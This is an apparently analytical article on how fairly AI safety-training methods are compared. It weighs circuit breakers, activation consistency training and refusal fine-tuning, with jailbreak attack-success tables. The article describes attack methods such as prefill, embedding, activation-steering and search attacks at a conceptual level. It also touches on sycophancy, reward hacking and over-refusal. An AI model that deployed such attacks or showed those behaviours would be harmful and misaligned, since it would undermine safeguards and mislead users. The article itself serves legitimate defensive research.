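The average runs over every layer $l$ and the token positions $t$ in the two prompts' shared ending. If the activation on the plain prompt is (1, 0) and the one on the disguised prompt is (0.8, 0.6), the squared distance is 0.40. It is zero only when the vectors are identical. Any perpendicular direction satisfies the rerouting loss, whereas ACT has an exact target that the model can already continue from.

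Before training, Irpan and colleagues checked that matching activations would help. They took multiple-choice questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and, as the model processed each one, copied in the activations from the same question without the suggestion. Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google, then avoided the suggested answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% normally. Copying the activations at one layer raised the figure only to 65%, which is why ACT works on all layers. When they trained on all token positions, the model's behaviour diverged, so they restricted the loss to the ending that the two prompts share.

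For the jailbreak experiment, they built the pairs from HarmBench requests, disguising each in several ways. They kept a pair only if the original model refused the plain request and answered the disguised one. This left between 830 and 1,330 pairs, depending on how readily the starting model refused. They ran the experiment on four Gemma models and on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much larger commercial model from Google, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. They trained only the attention blocks, the components that mix in information from earlier tokens, and searched for the best learning rate separately for each method. So both methods had the same starting models, requests, trainable weights and type of search, unlike the methods compared in the circuit breakers paper.

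The comparison included two more output-supervised baselines. The DPO arm used the model's answer to the plain prompt as the better reply and its answer to the disguised prompt as the worse one. The other arm used ordinary fine-tuning on what Irpan and colleagues call stale data, meaning answers written by an older model. Gemma 2 supplied the answers for Gemma 3, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

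They chose each method's setting using HarmBench and OR-Bench, an over-refusal test, and then reported results on other benchmarks. Only some of the disguises in the final test had appeared in training. The table gives the attack success rate on ClearHarm, one of the two safety tests. ClearHarm had 1,068 prompts after they applied the disguises.

| Model | No further training | ACT | BCT | DPO | Older model's answers |
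|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.4% | 16.9% | 2.1% | 2.2% | not run |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.3% | 13.5% | 3.5% | 1.8% | not run |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88.8% | 72.4% | 33.7% | 20.8% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 56.3% | 11.0% | 5.6% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8% | 52.2% | 2.9% | 3.5% | 11.2% |

ACT made all five models safer, but it left each with a higher ASR than any output-supervised method that Irpan and colleagues ran. BCT also beat ACT on every model in the other safety test, which uses jailbreaks from WildGuardTest. But ACT answered more harmless requests than BCT on both over-refusal tests for all five models, although those tests had only 86 and 105 prompts and several of the gaps are small.

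After ACT, Gemini 2.5 Flash had an ASR of 38.1%, averaged over both safety tests, and answered 88.3% of harmless requests, averaged over both over-refusal tests. After BCT, the figures were 5.7% and 75.5%. Which model is preferable depends on how bad it is to refuse a harmless request. Training with both losses at once gave 6.6% and 75.7%, practically the same as BCT alone.

Irpan and colleagues ran a parallel experiment on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, and the two methods performed about equally well. Gemma 3 27B avoided the user's wrong answer 67.8% of the time before training, 80.1% after ACT and 79.5% after BCT. They also combined this rate with accuracy on ordinary questions into a single score between 0 and 1, and ACT and BCT scored within 0.02 of each other on all five models.

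Similar scores might mean that the two losses train the model in the same way. Irpan and colleagues tested this on Gemma 3 4B by tracking each loss while training on the other. BCT moved the activations on the two prompts further apart, and ACT barely raised the probability of the BCT answers. So an output loss can produce the desired behaviour without making the hidden states more similar, at least for sycophancy.

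Irpan and colleagues had expected that consistent activations would either be too hard to train or would clearly beat BCT, because the activation loss constrains the model's computation more directly. They write that "this expectation was wrong". The result carries some weight because ACT was their own method, and researchers usually favour their own methods in experiments. A hidden-state loss can evidently do worse than an output loss when both use the same prompts. The result doesn't show how rerouting would do, because rerouting works in the opposite direction from ACT and the study did not include a rerouting arm.

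### What the shared prompts left unequal

ACT and BCT had the same requests, and neither received any other text from outside the model. BCT also processed the model's own answers, which ACT never used, but those answers and ACT's target activations both came from running the same original model on the same plain prompt. Three other things differed or were missing.

The weight on the ACT loss was 0.0001 in every run, while the weight on the BCT loss was 1. Irpan and colleagues searched over learning rates but not over the ACT weight, which they say worked well across model sizes. The small weight probably matters less for ACT alone than it seems to, because every run used AdamW. AdamW rescales each update by the recent size of the gradients, so multiplying a single loss by a constant usually changes little. The weight matters much more when two losses compete. Irpan and colleagues suspect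 that the BCT gradient swamped the ACT gradient in the combined run, so the 6.6% is weak evidence that combining the two methods has no added benefit.

The losses also applied to different tokens. BCT supervised every token of the answer, while ACT supervised only the end of the prompt. Once the reply begins, nothing in ACT's training stops the model from attending again to the disguise earlier in the prompt. Irpan and colleagues give this as one possible reason why copying activations still failed 14% of the time. The difference probably hurt ACT, but supervising only the prompt is part of ACT's design. A researcher could append the same refusal to both prompts and match the activations on its tokens too. This version would use the same answer text as BCT but keep the loss on hidden states, which would help separate the effect of the type of loss from the effect of the number of tokens it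 covers.

Finally, Irpan and colleagues did not mix harmless requests into the training data for any arm, although doing so is standard practice for limiting over-refusal. They left these requests out to compare the methods in isolation, and they expect that adding them would reduce over-refusal. Since BCT and DPO refused more harmless requests than ACT, the omission probably made the output-supervised methods look less helpful than they would in normal use. The difference in supervised tokens biases the comparison in the opposite direction, so readers can't combine the two into a single correction.

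For each model, Shah and colleagues trained ACT and BCT on the same 100 jailbreak pairs and gave both methods an extra loss on 100 harmless prompts. ACT's extra loss trains the model to keep its original activations on a harmless prompt, and BCT's trains it to repeat its original answer. The five models they used write out long reasoning before they reply, so BCT had to supervise hundreds or thousands of reasoning tokens per example, while ACT still supervised about six. ACT did better than BCT on most of these models when the attacks adapted to the defended model, reversing the earlier ranking. But the number of pairs, the kind of model and the harmless data also differed from the earlier comparison.

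### The source of the answers

The arm trained on the older model's answers lets us test how much the choice of answers matters, although Irpan and colleagues did not set out to test this. It uses the same type of loss as BCT and the same search over learning rates, but its answers come from a different model. On Gemma 3 4B, ClearHarm prompts succeeded 33.7% of the time after BCT and 3.9% after training on Gemma 2's answers. The wording of the answers made a difference of 30 points, compared with 39 points between ACT and BCT on the same model. On Gemini the order was reversed, with 2.9% after BCT and 11.2% after training on the older answers.

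The source of the answers also affected general ability. In the sycophancy experiment, the older answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much weaker OpenAI model. Gemini's accuracy on ordinary exam questions fell from 90.3% to 66.4% after training on them, compared with 89.1% after BCT. A paper that trained its refusal baseline on poor answers could therefore wrongly report that output supervision itself damages a model. That error would favour hidden-state methods, because ACT uses no answers and rerouting preserves the model's own activations on the retain set.

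Letting the model supply its own answers is safe only if it behaves well on plain prompts. Irpan and colleagues ensured this by keeping only the prompts on which the model started out safe. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) applied ACT and BCT to models that already had a particular fault. Both methods reduced reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting the scoring system (by 55.2% with ACT and 48.5% with BCT). Both made sycophantic models worse, by 18.8% and 10.0% respectively, though the BCT result could be chance. This is probably because a sycophantic model's own answers are poor examples to train on. The two methods mostly changed behaviour in the same direction, which suggests that the model supplying the examples matters at least as much as whether the loss applies to tokens or activations.

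BCT also fixes its answers before training starts, as refusal fine-tuning and DPO do in these comparisons, but an output loss doesn't have to work this way. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, have the model write new answers to the disguised prompt at every step. A frozen copy of the original then scores each token as if it had followed the plain prompt. The loss for token $y_t$ is

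$$\delta_t = \log p_{\theta}(y_t \mid x_{\text{disguised}},\, y_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{original}}(y_t \mid x_{\text{plain}},\, y_{<t}).$$

If the model being trained gives a token a probability of 0.6 after the disguised prompt and the original model gives it 0.1 after the plain prompt, $\delta_t$ is about 1.8, and training makes the token less likely. If the two probabilities are equal, $\delta_t$ is zero. This is output supervision because the loss uses only token probabilities.

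Han and colleagues compared on-policy training with a BCT-style baseline that had a comparable number of answers per prompt. For the jailbreak experiment, they trained on 100 HarmBench requests and tested on another 100, which rules out the simplest kind of leak. The two methods were nearly equal on attacks fixed in advance, with attack success rates on three models of 0%, 0% and 1% for on-policy training and 0%, 4% and 0% for BCT. In the sycophancy experiment, models adopted the user's wrong answer 15.4% of the time before training, 11.2% after BCT and 8.1% after on-policy training. In the jailbreak experiment, BCT also reduced gpt-oss-20b's accuracy to single digits on all three capability tests, while on-policy training preserved much more of it.

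The experiment has no ACT arm, so it can't show whether output or hidden-state supervision works better, but it does show that BCT is not the strongest way to use a given set of prompts for output supervision. Even if ACT beats BCT on identical pairs, as it did in some of Shah and colleagues' tests, it may still lose to an output-supervised method that trains on text the model generates during training. The other arms can't be given the same texts in advance, because the answers depend on how training has gone so far. Researchers can still match the prompts and the number of answers per prompt, but on-policy training needs more computing time for each answer.

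## Choosing and tuning the baselines, and counting the compute

A comparison of two methods can be unequal even when both train on identical prompts. The researchers who propose a new method usually choose which rival methods to run, how long to search for good settings for each, and how much computing time each may use. They also know their own method better than its rivals.

### Three kinds of baseline

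The untouched model is the starting model with no further training. It is a weak baseline, because most safety training on fresh harmful text should improve on it.

The strongest version of the rival approach is a more demanding baseline. For a paper about hidden-state training, this is an output-supervised method that its supporters would consider a good effort, trained from the same model with similar care.

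The simplest alternative to a new method is one a developer could set up in an afternoon, such as a line in the prompt telling the model to refuse harmful requests, or a small classifier that monitors the model. If it works nearly as well as the new method, many developers will prefer it.

The circuit breakers, RepBend and *AnchorRep* papers differ a good deal in which of these they include. Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) observed that attacks developed on one model often work on others with similar activations. To remove this similarity, *AnchorRep* trains a model so that its activations on harmful prompts stop resembling those of a second, frozen model.

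| Paper | Untouched model | Output-supervised rivals | Hidden-state rivals | Cheap alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | Yes | R2D2, on Mistral only | RMU and random-vector losses, in a smaller test | Safety prompt (image and software tests only), probes |
| Yousefpour and colleagues | Yes | NPO, refusal fine-tuning, DPO, and R2D2 on Mistral only | Circuit breakers, RMU | Safety prompt |
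| Wertheizer and colleagues | Yes | None | Circuit breakers, RepBend, RMU, CRL | None |

Yousefpour and colleagues offer the widest choice of baselines, and one of the output-supervised ones, NPO, did well on tests that need no access to the model's internals. Its average ASR on Llama 3 over five such tests was 1.1%, against 2.9% for the circuit breaker and 3.0% for RepBend. On three attacks that do use the internals, NPO's ASR rose to 26.5%, against 18.0% for the circuit breaker and 3.3% for RepBend.

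Yousefpour and colleagues attribute the difference to NPO targeting only the model's outputs, but their Mistral results don't fit that explanation well. On the same three attacks, NPO averaged 13.6%, lower than two methods that train on hidden states, RMU (23.3%) and the circuit breaker the team trained itself (about 28%). RepBend was again the lowest, at 2.8%. NPO's clearer weakness was over-refusal. On Llama 3, it answered only 43.2% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests.

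None of these papers tests the form of output supervision that Qi and colleagues proposed in 2024, which seems especially relevant to the dispute. Their work, which Yousefpour and colleagues cite, concerns "shallow" safety alignment, in which a model's refusal depends mostly on the first few tokens of its reply. Qi and colleagues proposed training on examples that contain a harmful request, the opening of a harmful answer and then a refusal. The loss still applies to output tokens, but the model learns to stop partway through a harmful answer.

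Training on refusals that begin midway through a reply prepares the model for the case that worries Zou and colleagues, in which an attacker has already got past the refusal. On Llama 3, the attack that writes the opening of the model's reply had an ASR of 84.9% before rerouting and 3.3% after. The missing arm would probably narrow the gap most on this attack.

Wertheizer and colleagues do not compare their method with an output-supervised baseline, but their own loss is partly output-supervised. For most models, it includes a small term that raises the probability of written refusals, alongside the term that pushes activations apart and others that preserve behaviour on harmless prompts. They call the activation term "the core security mechanism".

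The ablations on Mistral, which remove or change one term at a time, suggest otherwise. Search attacks against the untouched model succeeded 77% of the time. Without the activation term, the attack success rate was 0%, both for attacks developed on the defended model and for attacks transferred from other models. Without the refusal term, these rates were 5% and 6%, and 17.7% of replies to harmless requests were gibberish.

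The activation term evidently helped, because without it the model refused 32 percentage points more of the borderline harmless requests than the original model did. On Mistral, though, it seems to have helped more by limiting over-refusal than by stopping attacks. These were single runs on a reduced set of prompts, and the final settings for Llama 3 don't use the refusal term, so the result may not carry over. The missing comparison is a run with only the refusal term and the terms that protect harmless replies, which would have taken 15 to 30 minutes.

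### A probe on the same data

A probe is a small classifier that detects a property, here harmfulness, from a model's activations without changing the model. In 2024, soon after the circuit breakers paper appeared, the researcher Fabien Roger gave a 70% chance that a well-made probe with the same training and test data would match or beat the paper's method on robustness.

Roger argued that a model trained by rerouting must detect harmful text before it can scramble its own activations. If that detection happens inside the model, a probe should be able to find it and stop the reply.

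Zou and colleagues then ran the test and added it to their paper. They trained two probes, a linear one and a small two-layer neural network (an MLP), on the same harmful and harmless text as the circuit breakers. The probes read the activations for each token of the reply, at layer 16 of Mistral and at the last layer of Llama 3. If a probe flagged any token as harmful, the system stopped the reply and showed a refusal instead.

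A stricter probe catches more attacks but also stops more harmless replies, so comparing probes with circuit breakers is fair only if both interfere with harmless requests about equally often. Zou and colleagues set the probes' thresholds to roughly match the circuit breakers' rate of interference on ordinary user requests from WildChat.

| Defence | Mistral: harmless requests refused | Mistral: average ASR | Llama 3: harmless requests refused | Llama 3: average ASR |
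|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 80.6% | 2.2% | 32.6% |
| Linear probe | 3.6% | 19.0% | 6.2% | 9.0% |
| MLP probe | 3.6% | 14.3% | 6.2% | 6.8% |
| Rerouting | 3.4% | 11.2% | 6.2% | 3.1% |

The averages cover five test conditions. Rerouting beat both probes, and Roger accepted that his prediction had failed. But the MLP probe achieved about 96% of rerouting's reduction on Mistral and 87% on Llama 3, without changing the language model's weights.

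Two of the five conditions in this test use an attack that searches for an input to defeat the model, but the search didn't take the probe into account. Zou and colleagues point out that the probe might have done much worse against an attack that targeted both. This omission favours the probe, so it can't explain rerouting's lead.

The other three conditions use prompts fixed in advance, so the attacker's knowledge makes no difference. Averaged over those three, ASR on Mistral was 14.6% for the MLP probe and 9.7% for rerouting. On Llama 3, it was 4.3% for the probe and 1.1% for rerouting. Rerouting's ASR is therefore three to five points lower even when both defences face the same attack.

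Unequal tuning could still account for a lead of that size. Roger thought the two methods would perform equally well if they were tuned with equal effort, including the choice of layers and losses. He also guessed that adversarial training on Zou and colleagues' new data would do much better than the baselines in their paper, but gave an 80% chance that it would do worse than rerouting. This second guess favours the hidden-state method, but it is one informed person's guess about an experiment that nobody had run.

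The probe is a good baseline for deciding whether rerouting is worthwhile, but it is little help in evaluating output supervision, since it also uses hidden states. The output-side equivalent would be a classifier trained on the same data that takes the reply text as input.

### Twenty tries against one

Every training method has hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training starts, such as the learning rate, the number of steps, the layers to supervise and the weight on each part of the loss. A method's tuning budget is the number of combinations of these settings that researchers try before they report a result. Unequal budgets can make one of two equally good methods look convincingly better.

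Suppose that the ASR after training averages 10% for both methods, and varies from setting to setting with a standard deviation of 3 points. A team tries 20 settings of its own method and one of its rival's, then reports the best result for each. If the variation follows a normal distribution, the expected best of $n$ independent tries is

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{best}} = 10 - 3\,m_n,$$

where $m_n$ is the average size of the largest of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For one try, $m_1$ is 0. For 20 tries, $m_{20}$ is about 1.87, so the best result falls 5.6 points below the average. The team reports 4.4% for its own method and, on average, 10% for the other, and appears to have cut the ASR by more than half.

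Most of this advantage comes from the first few settings tried. Five settings would give 3.5 points and a hundred would give 7.5. A team that tries five settings for the baseline and 20 for its own method has therefore removed more than half of its unfair advantage.

The 3-point advantage may be luck. If some settings happened to suit the test prompts, the advantage would disappear on new ones. Zou and colleagues guarded against this by choosing their settings on HarmBench's validation requests, which are separate from the final test.

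But some settings may really be better than others. In that case, the 4.4% will hold up on new prompts, and the rival method could have reached 4.4% too if the team had tried 20 settings for it. A separate test set doesn't correct for this unequal tuning.

The real spread may even be larger than 3 points. Yousefpour and colleagues tested two Mistral circuit breakers, one that Zou and colleagues had released and one that they had trained themselves. The average ASRs over eight attacks were 11.7% and 19.2%, respectively. Both used the same loss, but the data and other training details differed. On Llama 3, RepBend beat their own circuit breaker by 5.4 points, about what the best of 20 tries would give in the example. They acknowledge that RepBend is sometimes sensitive to its settings, especially its loss weights, and that finding good ones takes effort.

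The contrast in effort is sharper in *AnchorRep*. Wertheizer and colleagues describe an extensive search for their own method's settings, and the final configurations for the five models differ in frozen comparison model, learning rate, number of steps and several loss weights. They trained the four rival methods with what they call the official recipes. The exception was CRL, another hidden-state method. Its default settings on Mistral turned every reply to harmless requests into gibberish, so they replaced those settings with the ones published in the CRL paper.

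The circuit breaker recipe they list differs from the original. It applies the loss at layers 18 to 30 and uses a single value of 10 for the coefficient $\alpha$, whereas Zou and colleagues used layers 10 and 20, and set $\alpha$ to 5 on Mistral. After this training, the Llama 3 circuit breaker answered 77.1% of the harmless but sensitive requests in OR-Bench with gibberish, and the Mistral one 22.1%.

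Wertheizer and colleagues' own experiments make it hard to rule out tuning as a cause of the rival methods' poor trade-off between safety and usefulness. They argue that the trade-off "is not a tuning artifact" because it appears on both models. But their own method, *AnchorRep*, had the same trouble on Mistral, where their standard learning rate led to gibberish in 30% to 100% of replies to harmless requests. Cutting the rate to a quarter eliminated the gibberish. On the same model, switching the source of harmless but sensitive training prompts from XSTest to WildGuardMix raised the gibberish from 0% to 29%, so they kept XSTest for *AnchorRep*, but they trained all four rivals on WildGuardMix.

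They also varied the five loss weights one at a time on Mistral, trying four other values for each. All 20 changes made the model exceed at least one of their limits on lost usefulness. (Two of the 20 rows in their table are identical in every column, so one is probably a copying error.) If another team had trained *AnchorRep* once as a baseline with slightly wrong loss weights, it would have looked like a poor method.

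The same thing can happen when researchers move a recipe to a new model. *HARC* (2026), a paper on another method that acts on activations, retrained circuit breakers as a baseline for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. When the Llama settings were used on Qwen, the loss stopped improving early and attacks still succeeded too often.

The researchers therefore raised $\alpha$ to 32 and trained for 500 steps of 64 examples each. That is 32,000 examples, about 13 times as many as in the original 150 steps of 16. Under the original recipe, the competing method would have been undertrained, which would have favored their own. The change makes the comparison fairer, though the two methods may still have had unequal tuning budgets.

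### A loss that "fails to converge"

The circuit breakers paper contains a case where a tuning budget may have decided a result. Zou and colleagues chose their rerouting loss partly because RMU failed to converge on Llama 3. The RMU loss is the distance between the activation $h$ on harmful text and a fixed random direction $r$, stretched to a chosen length $c$:

$$L_{\text{RMU}} = \lVert h - c\,r \rVert_2.$$

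The right length $c$ depends on the model, because typical activation length varies between models. If $c$ is much too small, the loss mostly shrinks the activations, and if it is much too large, the loss overwhelms the part of training that protects ordinary behaviour. Zou and colleagues write that this approach "requires extensive tuning" of the length.

Their results table nevertheless has only a dash for RMU on Llama 3, and they don't report which lengths they tried. They describe the target in that test as a random *unit* vector, which has a length of 1, so it isn't clear that they scaled it at all. A failure to converge is evidence about the method only if the researchers tried a wide range of settings before giving up.

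Other teams did get RMU to train on the same models, with very different results.

| Paper | RMU on Llama 3 8B | RMU on Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | Did not converge | ASR of 2.8%, below rerouting's 7.0%, with a lower MT-Bench score |
| Yousefpour and colleagues | ASR fell from 34.0% to 10.8%, average capability from 67.1 to 54.8 | ASR fell from 60.6% to 16.2%, average capability from 59.2 to 47.3 |
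| Wertheizer and colleagues | ASR of 5% before and 4% after, capability unchanged | ASR of 77% before and 73% after, capability almost unchanged |

The attacks differ, so the ASRs aren't comparable between rows. Still, it's hard to read the table as three measurements of one method. RMU changed the model so strongly when Yousefpour and colleagues applied it that the model lost 12 points of general ability, but it barely changed the model when Wertheizer and colleagues applied it. Readers who each saw only one of these papers would form definite but conflicting opinions of RMU.

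Zou and colleagues can fairly reply that the cosine in the rerouting loss ignores the length of the activations, so there is no length to tune, and that a method that works without much searching is more useful to a developer. This is a good argument for rerouting as a practical method, but it doesn't establish that rerouting beats a well-tuned RMU.

### Counting the compute

Compute is the amount of processing a method needs, usually measured in hours on a particular type of graphics processor (GPU). Rerouting needs very little. Zou and colleagues trained each model for 150 steps, which took 20 minutes on one A100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU.

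R2D2 needs far more compute because each of its 2,000 training steps includes a search for better attack prompts, which runs the model on many candidate prompts and keeps the best. Wertheizer and colleagues used the same type of attack for testing, with 512 candidates per search step. With that many candidates for each of eight prompts, one search step takes 4,096 runs of the model, so 2,000 training steps take about 8.2 million runs even if each includes only one search step.

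Rerouting takes roughly 9,600 runs, if each of its 150 steps passes 16 texts from each of the two training sets through both copies of the model. By this count, R2D2 takes about 850 times as many. The ratio in GPU time is smaller, because the search runs use short texts and most of them skip the slow step of computing weight changes, but it is probably still at least 10.

R2D2 used much more compute, which at first sight favours the output-supervised side. Rerouting still had the lower average ASR, which strengthens the claim that it is the better recipe. A developer with 20 minutes of GPU time could train a circuit breaker but would barely have started on R2D2.

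Compute also limits tuning, and there the advantage reverses. Twenty runs of rerouting take six hours and 40 minutes on one GPU. For a method that takes a day per run, the same search would take almost three weeks, and most teams would settle for one or two runs. In the worked example, that difference in effort is worth up to 5.6 points of ASR to the cheap method. A fair account of cost therefore includes every run:

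$$C_{\text{total}} = C_{\text{data}} + n\,(C_{\text{train}} + C_{\text{test}}),$$

where $n$ is the number of settings tried. $C_{\text{data}}$ is the cost of the training text, such as generating harmful answers with another model or paying people to write refusals.

Testing can take more compute than training. For each harmful request, Wertheizer and colleagues' search attack runs for 500 steps with 512 candidates, or 256,000 runs of the model. For 100 requests, that is 25.6 million runs, about three times the estimate for training R2D2. Repeating this for 20 settings would take too much compute, so researchers tend to tune against less demanding attacks. Zou and colleagues chose their settings using attack prompts fixed in advance. This keeps $C_{\text{test}}$ small, but it selects the settings that best withstand those prompts, which may not be the best against an attacker who adapts.

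A comparison of recipes should therefore give each method the same $C_{\text{total}}$, so that a method that needs less compute per try can make more tries. Comparing training signals still needs equal steps and tries for each loss, even if one loss then takes more compute.

A longer training run doesn't guarantee a stronger baseline. In the *AnchorRep* comparison, the longest run was CRL on Mistral, at 1,100 steps, and it did the most damage, lowering the MMLU score by 32 points. The circuit breakers were trained for only 150 steps and lost little capability. The settings also differed, so the number of steps may not be the cause.

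The compute needed to run a defence is separate from the compute needed to train it. After rerouting or *AnchorRep* training, developers can merge the small trained matrices into the model's weights, and each reply then takes the same compute as before. Output-supervised training adds no compute per reply either. A safety prompt adds a few tokens to every request, and a probe has to check every token of every reply, though it is tiny compared with the language model.

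### Released and retrained checkpoints

Researchers who want circuit breakers as a baseline can download the checkpoint Zou and colleagues released (a saved copy of the model's weights) or train their own. This choice can change the result of the comparison, and the clearest example comes from Wertheizer and colleagues.

They tested the released Llama 3 circuit breaker on MT-Bench, where it scored 7.20, compared with 6.44 for the original Llama 3. Safety training rarely makes a model better at conversation. The copy they trained themselves scored 6.24, a typical small loss, which they report as 0.18 before rounding.

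The reason for the difference was visible in the replies. MT-Bench has 80 questions with two turns each, so each model gave 160 replies. In 120 of the released model's replies, the model finished its answer, wrote the label that opens a new assistant turn, and kept writing, often praising its own answer. Its first-turn replies were 58% longer than the original model's, and 140 of its 160 replies hit the length limit, compared with 36 for the original. The retrained copy wrote no extra turns, and 34 of its replies hit the limit.

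Wertheizer and colleagues used Llama 3 8B itself as the judge, and it seems to have counted the extra text as thoroughness. On one coding question, the original model and the circuit breaker gave identical code, but the judge scored the original's reply 5 out of 10 and the circuit breaker's 9.

The probable cause is the model's stop marker, not rerouting. Llama 3 uses one special marker for the end of a turn and another for the end of a whole text. The files released with the circuit breaker set the second as the stop signal, while Meta's original files set the first. If the training code took the marker from the circuit breaker's files, the model would not have been trained to end its turns properly. Wertheizer and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it directly. In Zou and colleagues' own evaluation on MT-Bench, which is usually judged by GPT-4, the circuit breaker scored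 8.00 and the original model 8.05, so the model's score is not inflated in every test.

A paper that uses the released checkpoint could wrongly report that hidden-state training improves a model's conversation. A retrained copy brings other risks. The retrained Llama 3 circuit breaker, which used different layers and data from the original, had a normal MT-Bench score but answered 77% of OR-Bench's harmless requests with gibberish. The two copies give different results for the method, and neither is obviously the right one.

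Yousefpour and colleagues included both kinds of circuit breaker in their main tables, which shows how much depends on the choice.

| Llama 3 8B model | Average ASR over eight attacks | Harmless requests answered (WildJailbreak) |
|---|---|---|
| Released circuit breaker | 8.0% | 52.4% |
| Retrained circuit breaker | 8.6% | 89.2% |
| RepBend | 3.1% | 89.2% |

RepBend answers 37 percentage points more of the harmless requests than the released checkpoint, but no more than the retrained copy. On Mistral, RepBend's ASR is 8.5 points lower than the released model's and 15.9 points lower than the retrained one's. The released model does better against attacks and the retrained one does better on harmless requests, so a paper that used only one of them could report a large or a small improvement, depending on the baseline and the metric.

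Comparing a new model with a released checkpoint shows which of the two a developer should download today. It doesn't show whether the new training recipe is better, because the checkpoint also reflects its makers' choice of data and settings, including their mistakes. Testing the recipe requires a retrained baseline, which can use the same starting model, training text and tests as the new model. The retrained baseline's performance depends on the skill and patience of the team that trains it, and that team usually wants its own method to do better.

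Retraining may also require rewriting the code. *HARC* re-implemented RepBend from its published description because an original training script no longer worked with the software in use. The loss printed in *HARC* squares the distances between activations, but RepBend's published algorithm does not. The difference may be a slip in notation. If it isn't, the rewritten method penalises large changes much more heavily relative to small ones, and the same loss weights no longer have the same effect.

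A team can check a retrained baseline by running the original paper's tests on it. If it comes close to the published scores, its failures on new tests are probably due to the method. If it doesn't, it needs more tuning before the comparison is worth reporting.

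## Which attacks are run and how strong they are

An attack success rate depends on both the model and the attack, so changing the attacks can reverse the ranking of two models, even if the baseline was carefully retrained. A comparison is biased if most of the attacks suit one method. Attack effort also biases it if the search for weaknesses works better on one model than on the other.

Researchers who attack image classifiers usually limit the attacker to tiny changes in each picture, so that every defence faces the same threat. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that language models have no comparable limit. Any text might draw out a harmful answer, and an attacker who has the weights can also modify the model. Any list of attacks therefore covers only some of the possible ones, and the team that chooses them has often built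 one of the models it tests.

### The attacks behind the circuit breaker average

Zou and colleagues report averages over ten conditions. The plain request and six of the attacks come from earlier work. Zou and colleagues added the other three attacks, which need more control over the model than an ordinary user has. A prefill attack writes the opening words of the model's reply, an embedding attack optimizes the numbers that represent the prompt instead of its words, and the third attack changes the model's activations to weaken its tendency to refuse.

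Their published scores are detailed enough to recompute the averages without these three.

| Model | All ten conditions | The seven from earlier work | The three added attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 76.7% | 72.4% | 86.9% |
| R2D2 | 31.7% | 27.6% | 41.3% |
| Mistral with rerouting | 9.8% | 10.1% | 8.9% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 38.1% | 17.8% | 85.5% |
| Llama 3 with rerouting | 3.8% | 2.4% | 7.2% |

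The models rank in the same order without the added attacks, and R2D2's attack success rate is still almost three times that of the rerouted Mistral. R2D2 does better than rerouting in two conditions, translated requests and GCG (the search attack used in its own training), where it averages 6.3% and rerouting averages 9.3%. Over the other eight conditions, R2D2 averages 38.0% and rerouting 9.9%. R2D2 would have the lower overall average only if the first two conditions made up about 90% of the weight.

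The size of the improvement does depend on the added attacks, especially on Llama 3. These attacks account for two thirds of the unmodified model's total, because Llama 3 resists most of the older attacks fairly well. Rerouting lowers its average by 34.3 points over all ten conditions but by only 15.4 points over the seven older ones. Refusal fine-tuning on the same text, which the experiment did not include, would therefore have had much less room to fall short of rerouting on the older attacks.

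The choice of the older attacks may also favour rerouting. Zou and colleagues picked attacks that earlier work had reported as the strongest against existing models, most of which had output-supervised safety training. The attacks were therefore selected for beating refusal training, and none could have been selected for beating circuit breakers, which didn't exist yet. Zou and colleagues also limited their claims to single-turn conversations, so the average doesn't cover attacks spread over several messages.

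Tuning may have helped rerouting in the same way. Its settings were chosen using static attacks, which are fixed in advance. HarmBench supplies such attacks for both validation and testing, so the settings probably suited the kinds of attack used in the final test.

### Attacks that change the winner

The ranking of BCT and ACT depends much more on the attack. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) trains models with both methods against several kinds of pressure. It also introduces two methods that match other internal quantities, such as the weights with which each token attends to earlier ones. The table gives the results for BCT and ACT, and lower is better in every row.

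| Test | Starting model | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull of a user's wrong suggestion, relative to the starting model (five models) | 100% | 78% | 4% |
| Extra compliance when the attacker writes the start of the reply (two models) | 44% | 0% | 65% |
| Highly frustrated replies after 20 rejections (one model, everyday requests) | 62.4% | 0% | 89.6% |
| Adoption of a harmful character's identity after 32 facts about that character (one model) | 93% | 0% | 39% |

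Hidden-state training would look far better than output-supervised training if a paper ran only the first test, and far worse if it ran only the second.

The prefill result follows from the design of ACT. The activation at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. A prefill attack puts the attacker's text after the user's request, at the start of the reply, so the activations on the request are the same with and without the attack. ACT compares activations on the text that the two versions share, so its loss is zero before training starts. BCT's loss applies to the output probabilities at the positions of the attacker's words, where the attack takes effect.

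A loss of zero should leave the model roughly unchanged. That held on Llama 3.1 8B, where the extra compliance was 52% before training and 50% after ACT, but on Gemma 3 27B it rose from 36% to 80%, and Gautam and colleagues don't explain why. The BCT arm's data also included written refusals, trained with a small extra loss, and Gautam and colleagues describe no such loss for the ACT arm. Those refusals may account for some of BCT's success, though 0% on both models over 50 attacks leaves little doubt that BCT works on this threat.

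Not every hidden-state loss fails this way. Rerouting trains on the activations of the harmful answer, including its opening words, and in Zou and colleagues' tests it reduced the success rate of prefill attacks on Llama 3 from 84.9% to 3.3%. A prefill test therefore shows that ACT supervises the wrong tokens for this attack, but it is little help in deciding whether to apply a loss to activations or outputs.

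The frustration test measures reliability more than resistance to misuse. The user rejects the model's answer 20 times without giving a reason, and a judge model scores each reply for frustrated language from 0 to 10, with 5 or more counting as high. On maths puzzles, 89.3% of the starting model's replies at turn 20 scored high, compared with 0% after BCT and 86.7% after ACT. ACT raised the rate on everyday requests and left it about the same on puzzles, although Gautam and colleagues write that all the activation methods raised it on both.

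They argue that ACT lacks a suitable target here. The plain version contains only the question, while the other version contains a long conversation, so most of its text has no counterpart whose activations the model could copy. BCT needs only a calm answer to imitate. This is plausible, but they tested only one model and one way of lining up the two texts.

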